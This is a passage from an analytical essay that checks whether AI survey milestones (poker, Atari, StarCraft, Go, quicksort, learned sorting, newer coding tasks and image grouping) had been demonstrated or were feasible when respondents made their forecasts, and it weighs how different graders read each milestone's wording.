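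The two kinds of late answer still differ as evidence of what respondents knew. Anyone could have looked up the poker result, which had been public for three years, but no researcher outside OpenAI could have looked up ChatGPT in June 2022.

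## Game milestones: poker, Atari, StarCraft and Go

The best-known game results were at least two years old when the 2022 survey opened, so respondents could have known about them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's top Go players in 2016, Pluribus (poker) and AlphaStar (StarCraft) date from 2019, and Agent57 (Atari) dates from 2020. But a result shows that respondents forecast something already achieved only if it matches the survey's description of the task. The poker result matches, but each of the other descriptions has a condition that the best-known system didn't meet or that nobody tested.

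| Milestone | Closest result before June 2022 | Demonstrated? | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Pluribus, 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| All Atari games | Agent57, 2020 | On 57 games | Probably |
| Half of Atari games, 20 minutes' practice | EfficientZero, 2021 | No | Possibly |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar, 2019 | No | Possibly |
| Go with limited training | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | No | Unclear |

### Poker

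The one-sentence description, to play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", doesn't specify a variant, table size or type of opponent. The natural test is the series' Main Event, a no-limit Texas hold'em tournament, where players can bet all their chips at any time.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus, tested it at six-player no-limit hold'em, and published the results in *Science* in 2019. In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets in each hand) per 100 hands. The standard error was 2.5, so a break-even player would do at least this well about 3% of the time.

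In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. One of them was Chris Ferguson, who had won the Main Event in 2000. Pluribus won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

Unlike a tournament, both tests of Pluribus gave every player 100 big blinds at the start of every hand. In the Main Event, players carry their chips from one hand to the next, the forced bets rise, and anyone who runs out of chips is eliminated. The winner has to play well with both large and small stacks, and neither test measured whether Pluribus could.

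This probably matters less than it seems. Tournament players are cautious partly because they would lose more prize money by going out than they would gain by doubling their chips. But the milestone is about winning, and among equally skilled players, the chance of finishing first is roughly proportional to a player's share of the chips, so skill at winning chips should carry over to winning tournaments.

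Readers raised other objections in the comments on *Atari early*, a 2020 blog post by Grace about a different milestone. One was that winning the World Series mostly requires winning at tables of nine or ten players. Another was that poker programs don't exploit weak opponents. If someone plays 95% of their hands, a human professional adapts and wins extra money from them, while the program keeps playing its usual strategy. A program's advantage over professionals would therefore be smaller in the Main Event, which attracts many amateurs, than at a table of experts.

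Larger tables and different stack sizes seem to require only more computation. Brown and Sandholm computed Pluribus's basic strategy in eight days on a single 64-core server. A leading lab could very likely have repeated the work for tournament conditions within a year, which is enough to count as "feasible".

The standard is also lower than it sounds, because luck plays a large part. Chris Moneymaker, an accountant who qualified through a cheap online tournament, won the Main Event in 2003. The 2019 event had 8,569 entrants, so the average entrant's chance of winning was about 0.01%. Someone with ten times that chance would win about once in 860 years. Many amateurs play "well enough to win" if that means having a realistic chance with some luck, but no human has ever played well enough to be likely to win.

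A sensible reading between the two is that the system should play about as well as the professionals who have won. Pluribus beat one of those winners and a group of his peers, so the unanimous verdict of Alexander's judges looks right.

### All Atari games

The harder Atari milestone is to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge." Researchers usually test programs on 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s.

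*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the first program based on deep reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning with neural networks) to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari benchmark games. Earlier programs had each failed badly on a few games. MuZero, another DeepMind program, beat the human score on 51.

Most of the failures were in two kinds of game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to score the first point, so a program that learns from points gets no feedback until then. In Skiing, the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end of the run, which makes it hard to identify the mistake.

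Agent57 addresses both problems by learning 32 styles of play for each game. Each style has its own reward:

reward = points in the game + β × bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations

A high β makes a style explore, and a β of zero makes it play only for points. Each style also has a discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999, which determines how much future points count. A point 1,000 steps away is worth 0.00004 of an immediate point at 0.99 and 0.9 of one at 0.9999, so a high discount factor lets the program learn from a penalty that arrives much later. A controller tracks which styles have scored well recently and uses them more often. In Skiing, it soon settled on a style with a high discount factor.

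To compare games, researchers convert each score to a common scale:

(program's score − random play's score) ÷ (human score − random play's score)

In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human score is −4,337, and the best possible score is −3,272. If random play is 0% and the human score is 100%, a perfect run is only 108%, so the human score is unusually hard to beat. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score, or about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. It had passed the human score on 51 games after 5 billion frames, or less than three years of play.

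The table below shows how large the margins were. The 5th percentile is roughly the program's third-worst game.

| Score relative to the human score | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% |
| 10th percentile | 184% | 76% |
| 20th percentile | 325% | 171% |
| 30th percentile | 615% | 503% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Games above the human score | 57 | 51 |

MuZero was better on a typical game, but the milestone is about all of them, so the worst games decide it.

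Levermore and Alexander marked this milestone as unmet in 2023, but Grace had written in *Atari early* (2020) that the task was "more likely than not" already feasible. That would have been early, since the median respondent in 2016 gave it a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021, though only 19 people answered that version of the question.

Grace went through the conditions in the description. For at least 49 of the games, the human score came from a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played it around 20 times. She was less sure about the other eight games but guessed that the standard was similar. As far as she could tell, Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge, though she said she didn't know much about the technical details. Badia and colleagues used the same settings for every game.

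The word "all" is harder to satisfy, because there are hundreds of Atari 2600 games. But the benchmark's creators chose 50 of its 57 games at random from a pool of 123. They had narrowed a list of 381 to games that had their own Wikipedia page, had a single-player mode, ran on their software, and weren't prototypes or adult-themed.

Success on a random sample of games is good evidence of success on the rest. If six of the 123 games were too hard for Agent57, the chance that a random draw would miss all six is about 4%. However, the sample may not fully represent the other games, because researchers had spent eight years developing methods that worked on the sampled ones. Grace considered this and thought a lab was unlikely to need more than a year to close any gap.

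The scoring conditions are a more serious problem, and some of them favor the program. The tester could play for at most five minutes at a time. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that most recent studies let programs play for 30 minutes. In easy games where the program never dies, the extra time alone makes its score about six times as high. Agent57's median margin is much larger than sixfold, and the time limit makes no difference in games such as Skiing, where a run ends quickly. It could matter in some games with longer runs and smaller margins.

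Badia and colleagues also report Agent57's highest average at any point in training, which tends to overstate the performance of a program whose scores go up and down. Toromanoff and colleagues retested an earlier program, Rainbow, under stricter conditions. The software sometimes repeated the program's last action, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. The program also got no signal when it lost a life, and it had to choose from all 18 joystick actions rather than only the useful ones. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the human world record. A proportional fall in Agent57's scores would leave it well above the tester on most games, but could put it below the tester on three to five.

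The median world record is about 4,400% on the usual scale, where the tester scores 100%, so Toromanoff and colleagues consider it misleading to call a program superhuman for beating the tester. Some researchers have since adopted the tougher comparison. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) scores Agent57, MuZero and others against world records on all 57 games. But the survey's milestone uses professional testers as the comparison, so a program can meet it without coming close to a world record.

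This distinction may explain part of the disagreement about Agent57. MIT Technology Review reported that it played at "superhuman levels", while Alexander's table describes the task as beating the best human players. Agent57's median score is less than half the median record, so "unmet" is a fair verdict on Alexander's version of the task but a much less convincing one on the survey's version.

Levermore did use professionals as the standard. He also counted only public results, so his verdict is defensible if "all" means every game ever made for the console. But respondents were forecasting feasibility, and Grace's case is stronger on that question. Counting the task as feasible would raise the number of milestones feasible by June 2022 from 9–11 to 10–12.

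A result from September 2022, about a month after the survey closed, strengthens the case. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* describes MEME, a successor to Agent57 that beat the human score on all 57 games after 390 million frames, where Agent57 had needed 78 billion. In the game Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored about 3,100 after a billion. A lab could now train a program on several hundred more Atari games with a small fraction of the training previously needed. As with ChatGPT, MEME's abilities were already feasible when respondents answered the survey.

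The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had a similar problem when he graded his own forecasts from 2017. He had forgotten to specify some details of how to measure Atari performance.

### Half of the Atari games after 20 minutes

The easier Atari milestone requires a system to outperform "human novices on 50% of Atari games" with "only 20 minutes of training play time" and, again, no game-specific knowledge. According to the milestone's description, the original deep Q-network beat professional testers on 47% of games, but only after hundreds of hours of play.

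Agent57 and MEME don't show that the 20-minute milestone was met. Twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames, while MEME needed 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours, to score 41,000 in Alien.

The closest results come from a separate line of research on learning from little experience. In its standard test, a program plays 26 of the Atari games and gets 100,000 decisions in each, or about two hours of play. In 2021, EfficientZero, from researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, became the first program to get a median score above the human score on this test. It learns a model of how the game works and uses it to plan ahead, so it learns more from each minute of real play.

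EfficientZero therefore beat the professional tester on about half of the 26 games, after roughly as much practice as the tester had. This is impressive but doesn't meet the milestone, because two hours is six times the 20-minute limit. The 26 games are also an easier selection, since they exclude games that existing programs couldn't make progress on, and 13 games would be less than a quarter of the usual 57.

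The milestone's human standard, however, is much lower. A novice who has barely played a game should score well below a professional with two hours' practice, so a program could score far below the tester and still meet the milestone. The test has no novice scores, so it's impossible to say how far below. Later programs, such as BBF in 2023, improved on EfficientZero's results with the same two hours of play.

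Both graders were right to call the task "unmet" if only demonstrated results count. Whether it was feasible in June 2022 depends on how much EfficientZero's scores would fall with a sixth of the practice, and on how badly novices play. A leading lab might have managed it within a year, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the harder Atari task, where a program had already beaten the required human standard on a large sample of games.

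### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what their opponent is doing. The milestone is to "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time". The description adds the condition that the system plays "given a video of the screen".

The condition about video is easy to miss because the milestone list that Grace and colleagues published after the 2016 survey omits it. The sentence there breaks off at "at least 50", apparently because of a typesetting error with the percent sign. The full descriptions they published with the 2023 results include the condition.

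DeepMind announced in January 2019 that AlphaStar had beaten two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil each. AlphaStar then lost a live game to MaNa. Later that year, an improved version played anonymously against ordinary opponents on the game's European server. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

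Levermore changed the verdict from met to unmet after Alexander objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. Alexander also said he knew of no progress since 2019.

That objection matters only if the milestone refers to champions rather than professionals in general, and its wording could mean either. Toromanoff and colleagues mention AlphaStar's match against MaNa alongside AlphaGo's against Lee Sedol as examples of AI competing against human world champions, but MaNa was a strong professional who had never been world champion. AlphaStar won ten of its eleven games against players of his standard, which is enough if such players count. Its rank in the top 0.2% isn't enough if only the very best count, because a region's Grandmaster league alone has 200 places.

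AlphaStar played Serral, the 2018 world champion. According to Levermore, it won only two games out of three, while Serral was playing under heavy restrictions. Two out of three is more than the 50% that the milestone requires, so Levermore's objection must rest on the restrictions. The sample is also tiny. A program that wins 30% of its games against an opponent would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time.

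AlphaStar's speed limits also complicate the comparison. A program can give far more commands per minute than a person, and it never misclicks. DeepMind restricted the Grandmaster version to 22 actions in any five seconds so it would have to win by strategy. The survey has no such limit. A commenter on Levermore's evaluation argued that a version with no speed limit should be able to beat the best humans, since even the version that beat MaNa was slowed down somewhat.

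This argument is plausible because fast and precise control of individual units is a large advantage in StarCraft. But no unrestricted AlphaStar has publicly played the top professionals. With practice, those players might also have found weaknesses in its strategy, as MaNa arguably did in the game he won.

AlphaStar also didn't play from video. The game gave it a list of visible units and their properties. The Grandmaster version got detailed information only about the area within its camera view, as a human player does, but still as data rather than images. The same commenter saw no particular reason why a lab couldn't train an image classifier to turn the screen into the kind of input AlphaStar used.

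That would probably have been possible by 2022, though the program would have played somewhat worse because of errors in reading crowded battles. A lab would have had to solve this problem and beat the best players within the same year. Both steps look achievable for a company with resources like DeepMind's, but neither has the kind of direct evidence that supports the harder Atari milestone. It still seems fair to say, as Grace did in April 2020, that AI was close on StarCraft but nobody had met the forecast exactly as stated.

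There has been little sign of progress toward the full description since then. In an August 2026 retrospective on its work on games, Google DeepMind (2026) still cited AlphaStar's 2019 Grandmaster rank as its StarCraft achievement. This may reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of ability. AI systems have improved enormously since AlphaStar, so a leading lab trying to finish the task today would start from a much stronger position.

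### Go

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. The first survey opened less than two months later and included the milestone "Defeat the best Go players". In 2022, the median forecast for reaching this milestone was still ten years.

The Go milestone requires a system to beat the best players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". A reader who misses this condition will conclude that AI researchers had failed to notice the most famous AI result of the decade.

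The question is about how efficiently AI learns, and the survey uses AlphaGo as an example of what wouldn't count. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life, so AlphaGo had about 2,000 times as much practice as the milestone allows.

A summary that drops the condition makes the forecast look absurd. Grace and colleagues include it in their short label for the milestone, "Go (same training as human)", but the label is easy to miss in a chart of two dozen forecasts. Go is not an example of a late forecast, but without the condition it would appear to be the most striking one, with a gap of 16 years between the achievement and the median date.

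Later versions of AlphaGo needed fewer games, but still far more than the limit. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned entirely from games against itself. After 4.9 million of these games, it won all 100 games in a match against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its training still took about 100 times as many games as the survey's estimate for Lee.

An improvement of that size may be possible. MEME needed 200 times less play than Agent57 to reach the same standard in Atari, and its paper appeared only two and a half years later. But a lab that wants a stronger Go program has little practical reason to reduce the number of games it trains on, because a computer can easily play millions against itself.

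The description also doesn't specify what counts as a game. Go programs look ahead by simulating possible continuations, just as human players imagine them. If these simulations don't count, a program could play 50,000 official games and learn from a vast amount of calculation within each one. Counting them would make the limit far stricter for a program than for a person, since the positions Lee Sedol has worked through in his head aren't counted.

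The verdict for 2022 is the same under either reading, because no known system had beaten the best players after training on anything close to 50,000 games. In a 2026 retrospective, Google DeepMind praises AlphaGo Zero for learning without human data, and AlphaZero for mastering chess, shogi and Go with a single algorithm. Neither achievement reduces the training games to the number a person could play in a lifetime, the only part of the milestone still missing in 2016.

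## Code milestones: writing quicksort and learning to sort

Unlike the Go milestone, which limits how much a system can practice, two milestones about sorting limit what information it can have. The first is to write Python code for quicksort, a sorting method, and the second is to learn to sort lists much longer than any in the training data. Levermore and Alexander marked both as met. The case for the first depends on what "given only" means, and the case for the second is weak however the milestone is interpreted.

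### How quicksort works

Quicksort picks one number from a list, called the pivot, and splits the other numbers into those that are smaller and those that are larger. It then does the same to each of the two new lists until no list has more than one number. If the pivot is always the last number, the list 5, 2, 8, 1, 4 takes three splits:

| List | Pivot | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 8, 1, 4 | 4 | 2, 1 | 5, 8 |
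| 2, 1 | 1 | none | 2 |
| 5, 8 | 8 | 5 | none |

Putting each pivot back between its two lists gives 1, 2, 4, 5, 8. In Python, the whole method takes seven lines:

```
def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    pivot = items[-1]
    smaller = [x for x in items[:-1] if x <= pivot]
    larger = [x for x in items[:-1] if x > pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
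```

Quicksort is much faster on long lists than simpler methods such as bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through the list and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. To sort 1,000 numbers in random order, quicksort needs about 11,000 comparisons on average, while bubble sort needs up to 499,500.

### The Python task and the research behind it

The milestone is to "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort." Grace and colleagues add that being able to sort lists isn't enough, and they ask respondents to suppose that the system is "given only" two things:

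- a definition of a sorted list
- a few examples that show quicksort putting lists in order

This wording makes more sense as a description of research from around 2016, when several groups were training neural networks to learn a procedure from examples of it. A user who wants a program today would type "write quicksort in Python".

Some of these networks were trained only on questions and answers. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) introduced one, the Neural GPU, which learned to add and multiply binary numbers of up to about 2,000 digits, far longer than those in its training data. But Freivalds and Liepins (2017) note in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* that only a tiny fraction of trained Neural GPUs worked well on longer inputs. All the networks they trained with their improved design handled inputs 100 times longer, with less than 1% error.

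Other networks learned from every step of the procedure. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network on execution traces, which record each action a program takes as it runs. For bubble sort, a trace lists every comparison, swap and move along the list. The network was trained on 64 traces for each list length from 2 to 20, 1,216 in total, and learned to sort lists of up to about 60 single-digit numbers. On longer lists it took the wrong number of steps. A standard network trained on the same number of examples failed on lists longer than 25.

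In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) did the same for quicksort with just four traces, all from lists of five numbers. They rewrote the traces so that the procedure called itself on smaller lists, as the Python code above does. The network then sorted every test list correctly, including lists of 70 numbers. When trained on ordinary traces, its accuracy was 73% on lists of 11 numbers, 30% on lists of 20 and zero on lists of 70.

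Four traces of quicksort match the survey's description, "several examples of lists undergoing sorting by quicksort", almost exactly. But this network doesn't meet the milestone, because it carries out quicksort without writing any code. The code requirement was probably meant to exclude such networks. The milestone requires the next step in the same line of research, a system that takes examples of the procedure and writes it as a program people can read.

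### What Codex could do

Both graders had in mind Codex, which came from a different line of research. Codex is an OpenAI language model that learned to write code from a very large amount of public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how OpenAI tested it on a set of problems called HumanEval.

HumanEval has 164 Python problems, each with a plain-English description and a set of automated tests (*A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks*, 2024). The model writes code from the description, and a solution counts only if it passes all the tests. The main measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

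| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, largest version (2021) | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| code-davinci-002, a successor (2022) | 47.0% | 74.9% | 92.1% |

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports these scores. Codex could have met the milestone despite a success rate of 28.8%, because that figure is an average over easy and hard problems. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 97% of them within ten attempts. It solved only 47%, so it must have succeeded fairly reliably on some problems and almost never on others. Quicksort was very likely among the easy ones, because it is a standard exercise for programming students and public code contains a huge number of copies of it.

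HumanEval tests whether code gives the right answers, but the milestone also requires code to be concise and easy to read. This gap is minor for quicksort, since the copies of it that Codex learned from are mostly short and readable. The main objection also comes from the large number of these copies.

### What "given only" means

Stein-Perlman objected that Codex's training data included finished quicksort programs. Levermore, however, took "given" to mean what a system receives when someone uses it, and argued that a condition about training would have been worded "trained only on". He wasn't certain, and said he might have misunderstood the task.

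Levermore is clearly right about the StarCraft task, which is his main evidence. If the system could only ever learn from the video of the screen, it would have to beat the best players the first time it saw the game. But several other milestones have similar wording, and they don't all support him.

| Milestone | Wording | What the wording limits | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | "given a video of the screen" | Input during play | Levermore's |
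| Go | "training only on as many games" as the best players | Training | Levermore's |
| Translating an unfamiliar spoken language | "given only unlimited films with subtitles" in that language | Training | Stein-Perlman's |
| Sorting long lists | "without being given the form of the solution" | Training | Stein-Perlman's |
| Playing a random computer game | "The system may train on other games" | Training | Stein-Perlman's |

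The Go task supports Levermore's reading because it shows that the survey's designers sometimes used the word "training" when they wanted to limit training. But the speech task is better evidence because it is the only other task with the exact phrase "given only", and Levermore's reading doesn't work there. A system that had already learned the language from dictionaries and translated books could watch a subtitled film and translate it, but the language would no longer be new to the system.

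The speech task also has a second sentence, which lets the system use training data for other languages. That sentence would be unnecessary if "given only" had nothing to do with training. The tasks about random computer games and recognising a new object have similar exceptions, but the Python task does not.

The sorting task is the closest comparison because it covers the same subject and cites the same research. According to its description, Reed and de Freitas's network could already sort longer lists, but had learned from traces that contain "a lot of information about the form of the solution". In this task, being "given" something plainly includes seeing it in training.

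Another weakness of the StarCraft comparison is that a player needs video of the screen during a game, whereas examples of quicksort at work were training data in the research of the time. Stein-Perlman's reading therefore seems closer to what the designers meant in 2016, although they can hardly have had large language models in mind.

A reading between the two would let a system train on any amount of Python code that doesn't include sorting programs. The exceptions in the other tasks similarly allow training on other languages, games or objects, but not on the one in the test. This seems the most sensible version of the task, because a system that had never seen any Python could hardly write it.

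### Whether AI had met the Python milestone by 2022

On Levermore's reading, Codex very likely met the milestone in 2021, though nobody seems to have published the exact test. Levermore says Codex gets no more than the two permitted items, and often less, but a typical request includes the word "quicksort", which isn't one of them. The name would be useless to a system that had never seen the method, but it lets Codex draw on thousands of finished programs. A fair test would leave out the name and show the model a few lists at each stage of sorting, like the table of splits above. That would have been a harder test, though Codex might well have recognised the method.

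On the stricter readings, nobody had demonstrated the milestone by June 2022, and no lab had a practical reason to try. It may still have been feasible. A leading lab could have removed the sorting programs from its training data, trained a new model and tested it within a year. The removal would have been difficult, because textbooks, forum posts and code in other programming languages also explain quicksort. It's unclear whether a model of that period could have worked out the method from a few examples.

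The number of late forecasts depends on how strictly one reads the Python milestone. Alexander's judges dated three milestones to before the 2022 survey. On a strict reading, only poker and image grouping still count, and the median answer of 2025 for Python may not have been late.

The respondents probably didn't read the task so strictly. Their expected wait seems to have fallen by about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, even though ChatGPT had also learned from public code and so came no closer to meeting a strict version of "given only". The drop makes more sense if respondents were thinking about whether AI could write simple programs in general. In that case, their 2022 forecast was late, since Codex had already been public for about a year.

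In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a later review of forecasts, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes the task only as writing "simple Python code" and says that AI could "maybe" do it in 2023 and "definitely" by 2024. It is hard to find a reading of the task that fits these dates, because Codex could write simple Python code in 2021, and if seeing quicksort in training disqualifies Codex, the models of 2024 are disqualified too.

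### Learning to sort long lists

The other sorting milestone is to "Learn to efficiently sort lists of numbers much larger than in any training set". Its description compares this to what Neural GPUs can do for addition and adds a condition about the form of the solution.

Levermore's evidence is a method called Learned Sort. In *The Case for a Learned Sorting Algorithm*, Kristo, Vaidya and colleagues (2020) tested it on up to a billion numbers. On average, it was 3.4 times as fast as the standard C++ sorting function and 1.5 times as fast as radix sort, a method that sorts numbers digit by digit. Levermore said nobody had tried to find faults in his reasoning on this milestone. Stein-Perlman at first considered the milestone unmet but later deferred to him.

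Learned Sort works by estimating where each number belongs. Suppose a list has a million numbers, and a model estimates that 25% of them are smaller than 310. The number 310 should then go at about position 250,000. In general:

position = estimated share of smaller numbers × length of the list

The model doesn't have to be complicated. Kristo and colleagues considered neural networks too slow and used layers of straight-line formulas, each with a slope and a starting value. The full procedure has six steps:

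| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Take about 1% of the list and sort it | An ordinary sorting program |
| Fit the model to the sorted sample | Learned |
| Use the model to divide the whole list into smaller and smaller groups | Designed by people, with learned estimates |
| Use the model again to order the numbers within each small group | Designed by people, with learned estimates |
| Correct any mistakes with insertion sort, a simple method that suits lists already nearly in order | Designed by people |
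| Sort the numbers that didn't fit into their groups, and merge them with the rest | An ordinary sorting program |

The system learns only how the numbers in one particular list are spread out, not how to sort. To learn the spread, it needs a sorted sample, and *Towards Parallel Learned Sorting* (2022) explains that the sample has to come from another algorithm.

Learning makes the method faster, but the sorting is correct because of the parts that people designed. If the model were replaced with a very bad one, numbers would land in the wrong places and the last two steps would take far longer, but the list would still come out in the right order.

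Even the speed comes partly from human engineering. Kristo and colleagues first tried a simpler version on a billion whole numbers in random order, chosen so that each number was its own position in the sorted list. The model's estimates were therefore perfect and took no time to calculate. This version took 38.7 seconds, while radix sort took 37.5. Writing numbers to scattered places in the computer's memory slowed it down. The team solved this by dividing the list into groups, an idea it took from radix sort. Other specialists wrote in *Engineering In-place (Shared-memory) Sorting Algorithms* (2020) that Learned Sort can be viewed as a generalization of radix sort.

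People also had to fix the method when it performed badly. In lists with many repeated numbers, the model sends all copies of a number to the same group, which overflows. Kristo, Vaidya and Kraska (2021) report in *Defeating duplicates* that sorting was 22% slower when 72% of the numbers were repeats. They considered several solutions and redesigned the algorithm by hand. The new version still ends with insertion sort to guarantee the right order.

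Learned Sort meets the length condition, but only trivially, because a list of a billion numbers is 100 times as long as the sample of ten million that the model learns from. It clearly fails the condition on the solution's form, because people supplied almost all of the solution. Reed and de Freitas's network at least had to learn the steps of bubble sort from examples, and the survey's designers thought even those examples were too much help.

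Alexander's judges seem to have relied on ChatGPT instead, but it has the same problem as Codex. Its training data included many sorting programs, and therefore the full form of the solution. Stein-Perlman strongly believes that language models don't count for either sorting task.

### Closer attempts, and AlphaDev

A less famous paper, *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (2018), comes closer to the milestone. It describes a network that learned to sort by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task and no traces to copy. The network succeeded in 62 of 100 training runs. In some runs it learned bubble sort, and in others selection sort, which repeatedly finds the largest remaining number. Both methods work on lists of any length.

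The network still had some help. It learned in stages, first to compare and swap two numbers, then to find the largest number in a list, and then to sort. The researchers chose these stages and supplied some basic actions, including one that moves a pointer along the list until it reaches another pointer. The stages and actions reveal part of the solution, though much less than a full trace would.

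Efficiency is the bigger obstacle, because both methods need about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 numbers. But the survey's designers may not have meant "efficiently" very strictly. They wrote that Reed and de Freitas's network could do the task except that it received help, even though it used bubble sort on lists only three times as long as those in training. By that standard, the 2018 network has a reasonable claim to the milestone, and a better one than Learned Sort.

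AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind presented in *Nature* in June 2023, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Without being shown how to sort, it started with an empty program and added one low-level instruction at a time, with rewards for programs that were correct and fast. It found programs for sorting lists of three to five numbers that were faster than the best ones people had written, and engineers added them to a standard C++ library.

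AlphaDev therefore meets the condition that Learned Sort fails, but it doesn't meet the one about length. Each of its programs works only for lists up to a fixed length, which is five at most. The library sorts long lists slightly faster with AlphaDev's programs, but only because a method designed by people breaks those lists into short ones. AlphaDev doesn't meet the Python milestone either, since it writes in a low-level language that is hard for people to read.

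AlphaDev appeared less than a year after the 2022 survey opened, so everything it could do was feasible at the time. A lab with a system that could discover short sorting programs from scratch, and with published work on networks that handle longer lists, might well have met the whole milestone within a year. But nobody is known to have run that experiment, so sorting is a doubtful case for feasibility. Without Learned Sort, AI had demonstrated at most four or five of the milestones before the 2022 survey, depending on whether the 2018 network counts.

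### The coding tasks added in 2023

Three of the seven tasks that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 are about software. Their descriptions are much closer to the way people now use AI:

- **Payment website:** build a website from scratch that can take payments, including the part users see, the part that runs on the server and a secure payment system. The system gets a set of specifications.
- **Fine-tuning:** download an open-source language model and train it further, so that its score improves on a benchmark chosen in advance. The system gets a one-sentence description.
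- **Security flaw:** find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users. The system again gets one sentence.

In all three, the system has to work "without more input from humans". Here, "given" clearly means what the system receives when someone uses it, which is how Levermore read it in the Python task. But the designers wrote these descriptions seven years later, when giving instructions to a language model had become normal, so they are weak evidence of what the 2016 wording meant.

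The aggregate forecast gave the first two at least an even chance of being achieved by 2028, and the third within ten years. AI can now do all three, but the relevant question is whether a leading lab could have done them by October 2024, a year after the survey.

The security task has the clearest evidence. In August 2024, Team Atlanta, a group of university and industry researchers, reported that its AI system had found and fixed a previously unknown bug in SQLite, a database program that runs on almost every smartphone. The system was in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had to work without human help. The bug could crash a program, a fairly mild security flaw, but the milestone doesn't require a serious one. If such a team could do it ten months after the survey, one of the best-resourced labs could have too. The milestone was therefore very likely feasible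 when respondents forecast it, although nobody had demonstrated it.

Fine-tuning was probably feasible as well. By 2023, a short script using free software could download a model and train it on a chosen dataset, and GPT-4 could write such a script. The milestone requires only some improvement on a single benchmark. A lab could have chosen a weak model with plenty of room to improve, and had a year to make the process reliable. By November 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had published research tasks for AI agents that included turning the old language model GPT-2 into a better chatbot.

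The payment website is the hardest milestone to assign a date to. Companies such as Stripe provide ready-made payment pages, so the secure part may need only a few lines of code. In September 2024, Replit released an AI agent that could build a web application from a written description and put it online. But users of such tools usually answered questions and reported errors along the way, which the milestone doesn't allow. Its description doesn't specify how complex the website has to be or how often the system has to succeed. A lab could probably have built a simple online shop this way within the year, but a site that a business could safely run without anyone checking the code would have been much harder.

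## Vision and language milestones: from grouping images to school essays

The Python task is unclear about what a system may train on, but the image-grouping task is more explicit. The labelled training pictures must show "completely different classes" of object from the ones the system then has to sort. The new classes should resemble those in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both graders counted this milestone as met.

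### Grouping images

Alexander dates the achievement to 2021 without naming a system, but a method from that year fits the description closely. In *A Unified Objective for Novel Class Discovery*, Fini, Sangineto and colleagues (2021) trained a network called UNO on 1.25 million labelled ImageNet photos from 882 classes. UNO then had to sort about 30,000 unlabelled photos from 30 other classes into 30 groups.

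UNO learns to sort the new photos by training a network to put different versions of the same photo in the same group. It creates two altered versions of each photo, for example by cropping it or changing the colors, and assigns each version to a group. It then trains the network on each version, using the other version's group as the correct answer. Putting every photo in one group would make these assignments perfectly consistent, so UNO also spreads the photos evenly across the groups.

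The groups have no names, so researchers match them to the real classes in whichever way makes the most photos correct. On this measure, UNO's accuracy was 90.6%, and the average across its four parallel attempts was 89.2%. The best earlier method reached 82.5%, and random guessing would get about 3%.

The survey doesn't specify how accurate the grouping has to be, so the milestone's date depends on the grader's threshold. A method from 2019 had already reached 78.3% on the same test, so a grader who required 75% would choose 2019 or earlier. A grader who required 95% wouldn't count UNO.

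UNO was also given the number of groups in advance, along with the assumption that none of the unlabelled photos belonged to a familiar class. *Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) calls the second assumption "usually unrealistic". *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) reports that when the unlabelled photos include familiar classes too, an adapted version of UNO scores 57.9% on the new classes in a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The best method in that comparison scores 78.3%.

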